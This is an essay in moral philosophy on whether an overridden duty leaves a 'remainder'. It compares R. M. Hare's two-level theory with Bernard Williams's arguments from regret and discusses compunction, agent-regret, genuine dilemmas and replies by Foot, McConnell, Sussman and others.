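# Moral dilemmas, moral remainder and compunction in R. M. Hare's two-level theory

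## What happens when two duties clash, and what do Hare and Williams disagree about?

A moral conflict occurs when a person seems to have two duties and cannot fulfil both. Philosophers disagree about what happens to the duty she does not fulfil, and about why conscientious people often feel bad about it even when they are sure they chose rightly. R. M. Hare (1919–2002) and Bernard Williams (1929–2003) gave opposed answers. Hare's answer is part of his two-level theory, which says that people mostly act on simple principles learnt in their upbringing, and need a second, more exact kind of thinking when those principles conflict.

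Hare (1978) starts his argument in *Moral Conflicts* with a small example. He has promised his children a picnic on the river at Oxford when a lifelong friend from Australia turns up with his wife. They are in Oxford only for that afternoon and want to see the colleges. Hare ought to keep his promise and he ought to show his friend round, but he cannot do both. If he concludes that, all things considered, he ought to show his friend round, he may still think that he ought to keep his promise to the children. Hare says he is in some sense right to think both things, and the difficulty is to say in what sense.

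One quick answer is that the duties never really conflicted. The philosopher Anthony Kenny had told Hare about a notice outside a Yorkshire church that read, "If you have conflicting duties, one of them isn't your duty." On that view, the promise lapsed once the friend's claim proved stronger, so the children would be disappointed but would have nothing to complain about. Hare observed that many moral philosophers have not been able to treat the matter so lightly.

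A genuine dilemma, at the other extreme, is a moral conflict in which neither duty overrides the other, so that the person does wrong whatever she does. A moral conflict as such requires only that a person seem to have two incompatible duties, and nobody denies that this happens. Calling the conflict a genuine dilemma adds the claim that there was no right thing to do, even when all the facts are in and all the thinking is over. The picnic is a poor candidate. Agamemnon, who in the Greek legend must either kill his daughter or fail the expedition he commands, is a better one, and Williams used him as an example. Hare rejected this idea. He remarked that some people like there to be tragic situations because novels and films would be much less fun without them. He compared a person stuck in one to a rat in an insoluble maze, and thought that the hopelessness of the position gave the person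 good reason to reject the philosophy that had put him there.

Most of the dispute concerns cases between the church notice and the genuine dilemma, where a person has a decisive reason to honour one duty but the other still applies to him. In *Problems of the Self* (1973), which reprints his paper "Ethical Consistency", Williams treats many ordinary conflicts this way. On his view, someone can be convinced that he acted for the best and still think, without any mistake, that in a sense he ought to have done the other thing. A broken promise can therefore support his argument without an example like Agamemnon's.

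Williams also limits his discussion to conflicts with what he calls a contingent basis, in which circumstances rather than logic prevent the person from doing both things. Hare, for example, could have managed both the picnic and the tour of the colleges if his friend had come a day later. Williams leaves out the man who thinks that he ought not to go in for any blood sport and also that he ought to go foxhunting, since that man could not live up to his principles under any circumstances. He also leaves out clashes between a duty and something one would merely like to do. The remaining conflicts take two forms. In one, a person ought to do each of two things and cannot do both, as with the picnic. In the other, a single act has some features on account of which he ought to do it and others on account of which he ought not. Agamemnon's act takes this form when it is described both as furthering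 the expedition and as killing his daughter.

### Regret, remorse, guilt and compunction

Much of the argument is about what people feel in these situations, and the ordinary words for these feelings overlap. Regret is pain that something bad happened, and it does not imply that anyone did wrong. Hare regrets that his children miss their picnic, as he would if rain had stopped it. Remorse is pain felt after an act, together with the thought that one ought not to have done it. Guilt is the feeling of being in the wrong. It is very close to remorse, but a person can also feel guilty during an act, whereas remorse comes only afterwards. Compunction, in Hare's use, is unease before or during an act that breaks a principle one holds, and a person can feel it while quite sure that the act is right.

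That last clause sounds odd, but Hare gives a case that makes it less so. He is crossing from East to West Berlin with a young woman, Fräulein Schmidt, hidden in his baggage. Her father has already escaped, and she has convinced Hare that the East German police will put pressure on her to find out what her father and his friends have been doing. The guards ask what is in the trunk, and Hare lies. He has no doubt that he ought to lie, and he notes that he is being quite heroic. He is afraid of being caught, but he also feels guilty, and he thinks he would be a morally worse man if he did not feel guilty.

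Hare speaks of guilt at the Wall and of compunction over the broken promise, where he thinks "remorse" too strong a word, but he seems to have much the same state in mind. He is firmer in his later book *Moral Thinking*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he holds there that a person who breaks a simple principle on good grounds can feel compunction but not remorse. Williams says "regret" nearly throughout, and apologises for using the notion less clearly than he would like. What he calls regret often includes the thought that one has done something one ought not to have done, so it is much closer to Hare's remorse than to Hare's regret. A reader who misses this may think the two agree when they do not.

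### The two men and the order of their texts

Williams was one of Hare's early pupils at Balliol College, Oxford. Hare had entered Balliol in 1937, volunteered for the Royal Artillery when war broke out, and was captured by the Japanese when Singapore fell in February 1942. He spent part of his three and a half years as a prisoner labouring on the railway from Siam to Burma. Balliol offered him a lectureship before he had sat his final examinations. Another early pupil, John Lucas, recalled that they would spend a day arguing against one of Hare's settled opinions, with each pupil bringing to his tutorial replies to what Hare had said in the one before. They sent Williams in last to complete the refutation, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he never quite managed it.

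Hare and Williams wanted very different things from moral philosophy. Hare said his life's ambition was to find a way of answering moral questions rationally, and he usually believed he had found it. Williams thought there could be no theory that, given some facts, would yield a procedure for deciding moral questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he was always attracted to the Greeks' approach to philosophy and always repelled by Hare's. In 1990 Williams became White's Professor of Moral Philosophy at Oxford, a chair Hare had held from 1966 until he left for Florida in 1983.

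Williams began his criticism of Hare before Hare had published his two-level theory, so his early argument refutes the later Hare only if it still works once Hare can appeal to two levels. That argument appeared in "Ethical Consistency" (1965), in the proceedings of the Aristotelian Society. One of its targets is a view Williams found in Hare's early work, that a person who meets a conflict has to modify one or both of the principles that led him into it, and will then be ready for the same situation next time. Hare's lecture "Moral Conflicts", given at Utah State University on 5 October 1978, opens by listing Williams, Thomas Nagel, Isaiah Berlin and the existentialists among the philosophers who have made much of such situations. Hare replies to them by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking, as he had already done in other terms in a 1976 paper. He set out the full theory in *Moral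 Thinking* (1981). *Hare and Critics* (Seanor and Fotion 1988) collects thirteen essays on that book, with Hare's responses. In one of the essays, "The Structure of Hare's Theory", Williams attacks the two levels directly.

### What "ought" commits a person to, according to Hare

Hare's side of the dispute rests on two claims about moral language, which he calls prescriptivity and universalizability. Price (2004) calls them the twin pillars of Hare's theory in *Richard Mervyn Hare*, a British Academy memoir.

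Prescriptivity is the claim that a moral judgment prescribes what to do. Someone who says "I ought to take the children for their picnic", and means it, accepts an instruction to take them, whereas someone who says that the picnic basket is in the hall reports a fact. Hare said that the moral judgment entails an imperative, if necessary with the help of some facts. In an unpublished paper of 1949–50 he imagined himself as an interpreter in a Japanese prison camp, trying to persuade the commander not to send sick men out to work on the railway. The interpreter can make the commander see exactly what he is choosing, but must then leave the choice to him, since no description of the facts will make it for him.

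The usual objection to Hare's view is that people often admit they ought to do something and then do not do it, a problem he returned to more than once. Moral conflict raises a different problem. If "I ought to take the children" carries the instruction to take them, and "I ought to show my friend the colleges" carries the instruction to show him round, then a person who fully means both has given himself orders that he cannot carry out. A philosopher who thinks that "ought" and "wrong" merely describe acts can simply say that both acts open to the person have the property of being wrong. Hare asks why, in that case, the person should bother about it. But his own view does not allow him this easy answer, so opponents pressed moral conflicts on him as an objection. He needed to explain how a person could go on holding a principle, as a real prescription, while not acting on it in a particular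 case.

Universalizability is the claim that whoever makes a moral judgment must accept the same judgment about every exactly similar case, real or imaginary, whatever his own position in it. Price repeats the example Hare used in 1963. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. B may well decide to put A in prison. But if he says he *ought* to, he commits himself to a principle under which C should put him in prison, and he will probably not want to accept that. The argument works even if B owes nothing to anybody, because he must still be ready to say "put me in prison if I am ever in A's situation".

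In the picnic case, this means that when Hare says he ought to show his friend the colleges, he must be prepared to say the same of a case just like it in which he is one of the children, and of another in which he is the friend. From this he concluded that a judgment is acceptable only if it does the best, all in all, for everyone concerned, so people who understand what they are saying will end up judging as a utilitarian would. Many of his readers doubted that the meaning of a word could support this conclusion. Whether or not they were right, the conclusion explains his confidence that careful thought will settle a conflict, because it gives him one test for every case.

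A universal judgment can be detailed. "Always give true evidence on oath" is just as universal as "always tell the truth", because neither mentions any particular person, but it covers fewer cases. Hare thinks the principles people learn in their upbringing have to be simple and broad, so they conflict, but the judgment that resolves a conflict can be as detailed as the case requires and still be universal.

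### What they disagree about

The picnic leaves three questions open, and Hare and Williams are not equally far apart on all of them.

When two duties clash, the church notice implies that the one that loses was never a duty. Williams answers that it often still applies, even to a person who had a good moral reason for preferring the other. Hare gives up "I ought to take the children" as a verdict on that afternoon, because it would stop him doing what he ought, all things considered, to do. But he holds the principle "one ought to keep one's promises" as firmly as before. It is not obvious whether Hare's position accepts Williams's point or explains it away.

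Williams and Hare also disagree about what the feeling shows. Williams takes it as evidence that the overridden duty still counts. A man who has broken a promise for good reason may try to make it up to the people he let down, and it is hard to explain what he is making up for if the promise no longer counted. Hare thinks the feeling shows the effect of the man's upbringing. He grants that someone who feels guilty about a lie does in some sense think he ought not to be telling it, but denies that this can show the lie was wrong.

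Hare and Williams agree that we should want to be people who have the feeling. Williams thinks that regret at a broken promise is a reassuring sign that a person takes his promises seriously, and Hare thinks that a man who could break his word to his children without a twinge would be a worse man than most of us. They disagree about why we should want to have such feelings. Hare's reason is, roughly, that people with these feelings built into them will do better on the whole than people without. Williams objected in 1988, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that these feelings are a way of seeing the situation, and that nobody can see it that way while also regarding the feelings as merely a means to satisfying as many preferences as possible.

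## How does Williams argue from the feeling that remains?

Williams begins "Ethical Consistency" with two everyday conflicts that arise from the facts rather than from logic. In the first, a man believes that a certain person became a Minister in October 1964 and that this person is a Conservative. The two beliefs do not contradict each other, but the government that took office that month was Labour, and once the man learns this he cannot reasonably go on believing both. Williams calls such beliefs conflicting. Desires conflict in much the same way. In the second example, a man is thirsty and lazy, and his drinks are across the room. He may tell himself that he wants both to stay in his chair and to get up, which sounds like a contradiction. But he has no real wish to get up. He wants a drink, and the conflict would disappear if somebody brought him one.

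When a man discovers that two of his beliefs cannot both be true, the discovery itself tends to weaken at least one of them, since to believe something is to believe that it is true. Discovering that he cannot satisfy both of two desires has no such effect. If Tom wants to marry Susan and also wants to marry Joan, learning that he may marry only one does not make him want either of them less. Once a man decides that a belief is false, he no longer holds it, and if he says that he can't help believing it all the same, he is in a peculiar state. But a desire that he decides against can come back, as a desire for something else of the same sort or, if the chance has gone for good, as regret for what he missed.

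Williams admits that people do regret giving up beliefs. A scientist is sorry to lose a pet theory, and a father grieves when he finally has to accept that his son died in a shipwreck. But the father grieves because he wanted his son to be alive. Having once believed something never explains, by itself, why a person regrets finding it false, whereas wanting something is enough to explain regret at not getting it.

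Williams thinks duties are like desires in both respects. A man who sees that he cannot do both of the things he ought to do does not become less sure of either duty, and the harder he thinks about the conflict, the more pressing each may seem. He may wish the facts were different, or even that he had different moral views. But given the views he has, he tries to act for the best rather than to find a false duty and discard it, and in doing so he acknowledges both duties. After he acts, the duty he did not carry out can survive much as the desire does. It may survive only as regret, or he may still be able to make it up to the people he let down.

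So far this describes how people experience moral conflicts, and people can be wrong about their own situation. An opponent could accept this description in full and still say that the man who regrets a right choice is making a mistake.

### Is the regret a mistake?

The opponent will call this regret irrational. Williams replies that the word is normally a criticism, implying that a fully admirable person would not feel the regret. He thinks this is false, but he rests his case on the weaker claim that a person can deny it without misunderstanding what morality is. He argues that an admirable moral agent cannot be very different from a decent human being, and decent human beings do sometimes feel such regret.

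Williams then turns to Agamemnon, whose story Fives (2024) retells from Aeschylus in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*. Artemis has sent bad weather that holds the fleet at Aulis, and a prophet has revealed that the ships will sail only if Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter Iphigeneia. He decides to sacrifice her, saying "May it be well". Williams considers two ways of understanding what he suffers afterwards. Agamemnon may know that there was no better thing to do, or there may have been a better thing and he did it. Rational men no doubt reminded him of his responsibilities as a commander, the people involved and the claims of honour, and he may have accepted everything they said. Even so, Williams says, only "a glib moralist" would call him irrational for lying awake at night after killing his daughter, since he lies awake "not because of a doubt, but because of a certainty".

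The milder of the two readings of Agamemnon is more awkward for Hare. If there was no better thing to do, Agamemnon was in a genuine dilemma, and Hare can deny that such dilemmas exist. But on the milder reading there was a right answer and Agamemnon found it, which is all that Hare's method promises, and he still cannot sleep. Williams admits that extreme cases illuminate ordinary ones only indirectly, but he denies that they depend on the mythology, since people can get into tragic situations without irrational gods.

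The opponent can also accept that Agamemnon has sleepless nights but deny that they have anything to do with duty. Anyone would be distressed at having killed his child, as he might be at having had to do anything else against his inclinations, so the distress is natural rather than moral and does not show what he ought to have done. Williams thinks this separation is unrealistic. If a man believes that he ought not to cause needless suffering and is distressed when he causes it, his distress is one way in which he holds the belief. The opponent's account also fails to explain some regrets. A man who has broken a promise while acting for the best may have caused nobody any pain. He then has nothing to be upset about except breaking the promise, and that can upset him only if he thinks that promises ought to be kept.

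The example of the promise is the strongest point in this part of the paper because it makes it very hard to deny that the regret contains a moral thought. It does not show that the thought is true, and Hare, who allowed as much about his guilt at the Berlin Wall, could accept the example and still say that he was right to lie. Williams more or less sees this. He imagines the opponent falling back on the claim that the regret is irrational but that an admirable person will sometimes be irrational, and he remarks that this is a new position and "may well be correct".

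### What the argument was aimed at

Williams objected that several theories "eliminate from the scene the ought that is not acted upon". The objection applies most clearly to the view that moral judgments state facts. On that view, a person with two conflicting duties must ask which of two statements is true, and if he answers correctly he has avoided an error. He might then fittingly feel relief, pride at having got the right answer, or perhaps some self-reproach at having nearly got it wrong. But a father who has just told his children that there will be no picnic does not usually feel any of these.

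W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher of the generation before Hare, had tried to do better. He held that people have a number of general duties, which he called prima facie, and that one of these can still leave a person with some kind of obligation when something weightier defeats it. Williams calls this a valiant attempt but cannot see how it is supposed to work. In Ross's theory the defeated duty was a claim to be considered, and the person did consider it, so it is unclear why it should still have any influence. Williams also takes Ross's phrase "the most right of the acts open to us" as a sign that Ross was trying to have it both ways.

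Williams makes two objections to Hare's early view that a person should deal with a conflict by amending his principles. On that view, the person can regret only that he came unprepared, but what he actually regrets is not having done the thing he decided against. The view also implies that as long as he stands by his choice, no similar situation can ever trouble him again. Sometimes a person does learn that a principle was naive. But he may learn instead that he ought to keep out of such situations, and that lesson makes sense only if he thinks both duties really do apply in them.

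However, he cannot always avoid moral conflicts. Someone whose desires keep frustrating one another can try to want less, though Williams warns that a man who carries this too far may miss out on having a life at all. Someone who dreads being wrong can avoid having opinions. These policies may be sad, but they are not inconsistent. But a person may not ignore a moral claim, so he cannot admit that the claims on him were real and also decide to take no further interest in claims of that kind. Williams concludes that moral conflicts are "neither systematically avoidable, nor all soluble without remainder". He says "all" because he allows that in some cases finding a moral reason to prefer one duty does cancel the other.

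Williams leaves to the end the objection that most people would make at once. A person in a conflict asks "What ought I to do?", and the answer has to name one thing, so in giving it he seems to give up the other "ought". Williams replies that the "ought" in the question is a different one. Suppose the person asks two friends. One tells him to do the first thing, for moral reasons. The other tells him to do neither, but to go to the pictures and give morality a rest. The second friend's advice may be bad, but it answers the question, so the question cannot have been "Which of these am I morally obliged to do?" A person who decides to act on one of his duties has therefore not said that the other did not apply. This also explains why he would not naturally say afterwards "I ought to have taken the children". People would understand him to mean that he had chosen wrongly and would choose differently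 another time.

Williams also gives up agglomeration, the principle that if one ought to do each of two things, one ought to do both, to keep the two duties from producing a contradiction. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen (2011) thinks that giving up the principle is too crude a remedy.

The distinction between the two uses of "ought" looks rather like the two levels that Hare would later describe, but Williams and Hare draw the line in different places. In Hare's theory both uses are moral, and the more exact kind of thinking produces a moral verdict that has authority over the simple principle. In Williams's paper, "What ought I to do?" is a practical question to which morality contributes some of the reasons, and the answer cannot revise the conflicting duties.

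### Facts, orders and dinner engagements

In "Consistency and Realism", which he reprinted next to the earlier paper, Williams offers an explanation of why duties behave like desires in this way. If two people make contradictory assertions, at least one of them has said something false, and his reasons for saying it must be defective somewhere. But two people can give the same man contradictory orders and both have excellent reasons. He cannot obey both, yet nobody need have made a mistake. Similarly, one person who has good reasons for each of two incompatible orders will presumably give only one of them, but he has not learnt that his reasons for the other were bad.

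Rules are like orders in this respect. A committee may have one rule that anything of type A must receive a certain treatment and another that nothing of type B may receive it, and then face a thing of both types. If such things are rare, the committee may sensibly muddle through and keep both rules unchanged. A scientist whose generalisations conflicted in this way could not keep both, since one would be false. Williams thinks this is because assertions aim at truth. If moral judgments are straightforwardly assertions, one of any two that conflict must also be given up. If they are not, a person may be forced to accept both, with the best possible reasons for each, and nothing need be wrong "except with the situation". He thinks moral conflict is more like the second case, and takes this as some reason to believe that ethical realism, the view that moral judgments report an independent order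 of facts, is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* gives a cautious reading of the conclusion, on which ethics is less suited to truth than factual inquiry but may still be capable of it.

Williams's argument against the realists was just as useful to Hare's critics, even though Hare too denied that moral judgments report facts. Hare's "ought" was much more demanding than an ordinary order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a moral commitment overrides a person's other motives, so someone who professes one and then does something else is either irrational or did not fully mean it. On that account, the father who shows his friend the colleges, if he is not irrational, seems never to have fully meant that he ought to keep his promise, and then it is unclear what he has to feel bad about. Hare also could not simply accept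 that moral judgments sometimes conflict as orders do, because he was confident that reasoning would settle moral questions.

Philippa Foot replied to both papers in "Moral Realism and Moral Dilemma" (1983). She grants that, in one sense of "obligation", a person can have two obligations that he cannot reconcile, but she denies that this threatens realism. Social engagements can clash too. Suppose a man has agreed to dine with one friend on Friday, forgets, and agrees to dine with another that same evening. Keeping one engagement does not mean he never had the other, and he should phone to apologise. But it is an ordinary fact that he made both, and nobody would say that because they clash there is no truth about what his engagements are.

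This seems right, and it seriously weakens the argument against realism, but it has very little effect on Williams's claim about the remainder. If obligations are like engagements, then a defeated obligation is still there after the decision, as Williams had said. A reader can therefore agree with Foot about facts and with Williams about what is left over.

The argument in "Consistency and Realism" rests on a special case, a conflict that nobody can resolve because the reasons for and against doing something are equally good. Williams holds that the reasons for believing and disbelieving something cannot be equally good in the same way. Foot denies that this counts against there being truths about reasons. She draws a comparison with propositions that one may equally well assert or deny, depending on one's grounds. If the barometer points to rain and the forecast to sunshine, it is true that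 the barometer gives a reason to expect rain and also true that the forecast gives a reason not to. Someone who states both truths does not contradict himself.

Zangwill (1999), in *Dilemmas and Moral Realism*, thinks that replies of this kind leave something out. He finds two arguments against realism in Williams. The first concerns whether there is a truth about what a person in a dilemma ought to do. A realist can answer it by pointing out that we are often ignorant and that an obligation can be real without being decisive. The second concerns the rationality of the regret, and Zangwill says these replies do not answer it. A person may know that an obligation was real and that another outweighed it, but this does not yet explain why he should mind. Zangwill's explanation is that the person has a desire as well as a belief.

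### From regret to moral cost

In a 1972 note, Williams wrote that freedom from conflict is an indisputable ideal for a person's factual beliefs, but that almost all philosophers were wrong to assume the same about their values. In "Conflicts of Values" (1979), reprinted in *Moral Luck* (1981), he agreed with Isaiah Berlin that conflict is part of human values and not a sign that somebody has gone wrong. Fives notes that Williams also rejected the assumption that no other kind of reason can defeat a moral obligation. A reviewer of *Moral Luck* in the London Review of Books took him to hold that there is no strong reason to expect moral principles to form a tidy and coherent set, and that some of the conflicts between them will be impossible to resolve and a few of them tragic.

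In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams called the view he opposed "the morality system", meaning a family of modern ideas, Kant's above all, that puts obligation and blame at the centre of ethics. Its adherents reason that nobody can have an obligation to do what he cannot do, and that a person's obligations add up, so he must be able to carry out all of them together. They conclude that obligations never conflict, which is the view on the Yorkshire church notice. On this view, if someone seems to have failed in one obligation by fulfilling another, the one he failed in was only apparent.

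Williams most disliked one consequence of it, which Queloz (2024) quotes from him in *Moralism as a Dualism in Ethics and Politics*: "morality resists the notion of a moral cost". On this view, if a person does what he is obliged to do, anyone he leaves worse off may be sorry about it but has no moral complaint against him. Williams thinks that they can have one. The children on the river bank lost an afternoon that they would have enjoyed and that their father had promised them. He can have been right to break the promise and still have wronged them.

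This supports the remainder better than Williams's 1965 argument did. That argument relied on what the agent felt, so it depended on whether the feeling was a reliable guide. A complaint belongs to the person affected, so if Williams is right, the children have one even if their father feels nothing. But the change also makes it easier to see what Hare would dispute. He can agree that the children lost something when their father broke the promise, since he gives their preferences the same weight as anyone else's. He would say that the decision already took this loss into account, and he would ask what they still have to complain about if it was counted fairly.

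Williams returned to Agamemnon in *Shame and Necessity* (1993). Critics had found it incoherent that Aeschylus should make Agamemnon responsible for an act he did from necessity. Williams answered that the Greek verb has Agamemnon *put on* the harness of necessity, and he thought modern readers were too quick to assume that nobody can be in such a position. Fives points out that, according to the morality system, if Agamemnon had refused to kill his daughter and that had been the right choice, he ought to have felt no guilt towards the army even if the expedition had failed because of him. This implication is not obviously wrong. Fives thinks Williams needs a further step, because showing that a defeated duty was a real reason for acting does not yet show that a person ought to regret having gone against it.

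Queloz defends the idea of moral cost differently, by asking what happens to people who do not believe in it. He accepts the distinction between the moral and the nonmoral. Any society needs to encourage people to consider others, and it has reason to prefer someone who gives to charity on principle to someone who gives to look good at the Rotary Club, because the first is more likely to give again. He objects when people turn this rough distinction into a dualism, in which morality is a separate realm, supreme over everything else and free of internal conflict. He thinks this dualism attracts people because it satisfies their wish to control whether their lives go well and their hope that life is ultimately just, and because it spares them unease about the costs of acting rightly. But it also keeps them from seeing those costs, and he argues that this blindness has moral and political costs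 of its own.

Part of this argument depends on Williams being right, since people can be blind to moral costs only if there are some, but the rest holds up without that assumption. A politician who is certain that the correct policy wrongs nobody has little reason to look for the people it has hurt, and that is bad on almost any theory, including Hare's.

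## Does the feeling that remains show that the agent did wrong?

Williams used the regret that follows a broken promise to argue that a duty can still hold when another duty overrides it. Other philosophers have gone further, arguing from such feelings that in some conflicts a person does wrong whichever duty she carries out. If they are right, there are genuine dilemmas, and Hare was wrong to think that careful thought can always find a right act.

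Jean-Paul Sartre supplied the usual example. A student had lost his brother in the German offensive of 1940 and wanted to join the Free French, to avenge him and to fight forces he regarded as evil. But his mother lived with him, and he was her one consolation. He was almost certain to help her if he stayed, whereas he might go to fight and make no difference to the war. If he goes, he will probably feel guilty about leaving his mother, and most people would think less of him if he felt no guilt. But if he stays, he will probably feel guilty about leaving the fighting to others, and most people would think that appropriate too.

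In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, Terrance McConnell lists four claims that a person must accept in order to argue from such an example to a genuine dilemma:

1. Once he has acted, the student feels remorse or guilt.
2. The feeling is appropriate.
3. If he had acted on the other duty, he would have felt remorse or guilt then too.
4. The feeling would then have been equally appropriate.

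The argument also needs the premise, stated by Nair (2015) in *Moral dilemmas*, that guilt is appropriate only if the person ought to have done otherwise. It follows that the student did wrong by going and would have done wrong by staying.

The argument fails without the claims about the choice the student did not make. If he would have had a clear conscience at home, his guilt in the Free French may mean only that he should have stayed there. These are also the claims he is least able to check, since he has lived through only one of the two choices.

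How much the conclusion matters depends on what "wrong" means. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, uses the word for acts that are an appropriate ground for blame, condemnation or guilt. He points out that the less the word implies, the less it matters whether there are genuine dilemmas. Few people would object to the claim that the student left undone something he had good reason to do, but it is much more surprising to claim that he would have deserved blame, if only his own, whatever he did.

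An easy case casts doubt on this stronger conclusion. W. D. Ross described someone who breaks a fairly trivial promise to help a person in need, and who should then make it up in some way to the person he promised. Suppose he feels slightly guilty about breaking the promise, and that this is appropriate. If he had kept the promise and left the other person without help, he would have felt guilty, and with much better reason. The premise about guilt then implies that he did wrong in helping and would have done wrong in not helping. But hardly anybody thinks he did wrong in helping. So either what he feels is not really guilt, or guilt can be appropriate when a person has done nothing wrong. Those who deny that there are genuine dilemmas have argued for each possibility.

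### Is the feeling guilt or only regret?

McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, addressed the argument as its defenders then put it, in terms of regret. He replied that regret is appropriate whenever some good has been lost or something bad has happened, even if nobody could have avoided it. If all of a person's options are bad and she chooses the least bad, McConnell thinks she can regret having had to choose among them but cannot regret having done the most rational thing.

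A defender of dilemmas may answer that the student feels remorse, which is more than regret. On the standard account, remorse is appropriate only when a person has done wrong, so if the student ought to feel remorse, he has done wrong. But this argument is circular. Someone who denies that there are genuine dilemmas can agree that the student should feel bad, even very bad. She will not agree that he should feel remorse unless she is first persuaded that he did wrong, which the argument was supposed to establish. Earl Conee made the same objection in 1982.

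The strength of the student's distress does not show whether he would be right to believe that he did wrong, because regret and remorse can each be mild or severe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Edmund Santurri's example of an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg on a battlefield to save his life, without enough anaesthetic. She will feel intense regret at the pain she inflicts, but she is justified in not thinking that she did wrong.

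The objection succeeds in removing one argument for genuine dilemmas, but it does not show that the student's feeling is regret. The medic's case is also less like his than it seems. She hurts the soldier to save him, and if he survives he will probably thank her, so he has little to complain of. The student's mother gets nothing from his decision. She had a claim on him and he acted against it for the sake of other people, so he has to answer to her. It is natural to think that his feeling is about this, and the word "regret" leaves it out, since it also covers the medic's feeling and a neighbour's sorrow at a house fire.

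### Can guilt be appropriate without wrongdoing?

In "Moral Luck" (1976, reproduced on the website Information Philosopher), Williams describes a feeling between regret and remorse, which he calls agent-regret. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. A person can feel agent-regret only about his own past actions, or actions he thinks he took part in, and it involves the thought that he might have acted otherwise. It also tends to affect what he does. The driver may try to make some kind of recompense, even if only symbolically. Other people will rightly try to comfort him by moving him closer to the spectator's point of view, but they would have doubts about him if he moved there too easily.

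Agent-regret does not require fault, so it gives opponents of dilemmas a second way to explain the student's feeling. He may feel something that no bystander could feel, want to make it up to his mother, and still have done nothing wrong. Williams allowed for this. As Fives notes, he held that agent-regret involves a wish that things had been otherwise, but not necessarily the wish that, all things considered, one had acted otherwise. McConnell agrees with him on this point.

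McConnell tells a similar story. A boy of seven, sledding carelessly, slides under a car and dies. The driver, Bill, had the right of way, was within the speed limit and could not have seen him. McConnell goes further, though, and says that Bill's feeling is best described as remorse or guilt. He then imagines Bill saying that the death is terrible but was certainly not his fault, that he has nothing to feel guilty about and that he owes the parents no apology. All of this may be true, but it is hard to imagine someone who had just killed a child being so objective.

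The driver's guilt is a problem for the argument from remainder whether or not the guilt is appropriate. If it is appropriate, guilt can be appropriate without wrongdoing, and the premise about guilt is false. If it is not, decent people predictably feel guilt they have no reason to feel, and the student may be one of them.

A defender of the argument could reply that the word "appropriate" has changed its meaning. We may call a feeling appropriate because it is accurate, as fear is when there is real danger, or because a good person would have it. Bill's guilt is appropriate only in the second sense, since he is not to blame. I think this distinction hurts the defender more than it helps him. The premise that guilt requires wrongdoing is plausible only if "appropriate" means accurate, but the usual evidence that the student's guilt is appropriate is that we would think badly of him without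 it. That evidence supports only the claim that a good person would feel guilty. Someone who wants to prove a genuine dilemma must show that the guilt would be accurate whichever option the student chose, and cannot do so by pointing to our opinion of people who feel none.

*Guilt without fault* (2025), an article in the *Psychoanalytic Review*, separates the two in much this way. It argues that guilt without fault cannot be justified, but that moral people will naturally feel it when they have done something they care deeply about not doing, and could escape it only by giving up their basic moral commitments. *How Should One Feel?* (2002), a doctoral dissertation, rejects even the claim that the feeling does a person credit, and argues that a truly admirable person would not have such painful feelings after acting in a dilemma. If that were right, the argument would fail at its second claim.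 But most people would find it very hard to admire a student who felt no pain at leaving his mother.

Other writers have looked at what people do after a hard choice, since apologies and attempts to make amends can look like admissions of wrong. Simon Blackburn imagines a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team over Belinda. Out of decency, a good coach will probably talk to Belinda, encourage her and give her some tips, although there was no moral conflict and Belinda had no right to a place. So an effort to make it up to someone does not prove that anybody did wrong. But the children who missed their picnic differ from Belinda because their father had promised it to them, so they can reasonably tell him that he owes them a picnic.

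The doctor in Sussman's *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (2014) is closer to the father. She rightly leaves one patient in order to treat several others. Sussman thinks that she may then owe him an explanation, and should listen to his protests without taking offence. If she passes over the same patient repeatedly, his claim to be helped next time may grow stronger. None of this need express contrition. Sussman also says that the person who leaves his mother to join the resistance should feel no remorse, since he does nothing wrong, but must still act with compunction. Sussman uses "compunction" almost exactly as Hare does.

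Sussman thinks we can accept all this without agreeing with Williams that the traditional view of morality is mistaken. We need only give up the idea that a fully virtuous person's feelings match her judgment, so that she gladly does whatever she is sure is right. This is persuasive about compunction, but I am less sure about the doctor's patient, whose anger Sussman describes as reasonable but mistaken. His anger is mistaken only if he had no claim left once the others' need proved greater, and Williams would deny that.

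### The case for more than regret

Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that dilemmas are real, and the Stanford Encyclopedia names her and Williams as leading defenders of arguments from the feelings that remain. Her view, as Greenspan (1983) reports it, is that a doctor with two patients who equally need him ought to save each, though he cannot save both. The moral code gives him two opposing recommendations, so he is not merely uncertain which patient to save. The code is still consistent, because there are possible circumstances in which he could obey all its rules. This removes a common explanation of the feelings that remain. If the doctor feels guilty about the patient who died, he need not be worrying that with more thought he would have concluded he should save that one instead.

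Patricia Greenspan also defends guilt in dilemmas, but on different grounds. In *Practical Guilt* (1995), she holds that emotions need not involve judgments, whereas many philosophers think that feeling guilty is partly judging oneself to be at fault. She also holds that guilt can be appropriate in some cases where a person could not avoid doing wrong, and she sees it as a way of preserving virtue against moral luck. As I read this idea, a person whom circumstances have forced into doing wrong can still show by her guilt that she has not become indifferent to it.

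Greenspan's view answers the objection that it seems harsh for the student to judge himself at fault if he could not avoid doing wrong, which troubles other defenders of dilemmas. On her account, he can feel guilty without making that judgment. But the view is less useful to someone who does not yet believe in genuine dilemmas, because the looser the connection between guilt and the judgment that one has done wrong, the less we can learn about wrongdoing from someone's guilt. Greenspan can explain why guilt would be appropriate if the student were in a genuine dilemma, but this does not establish that he is in one.

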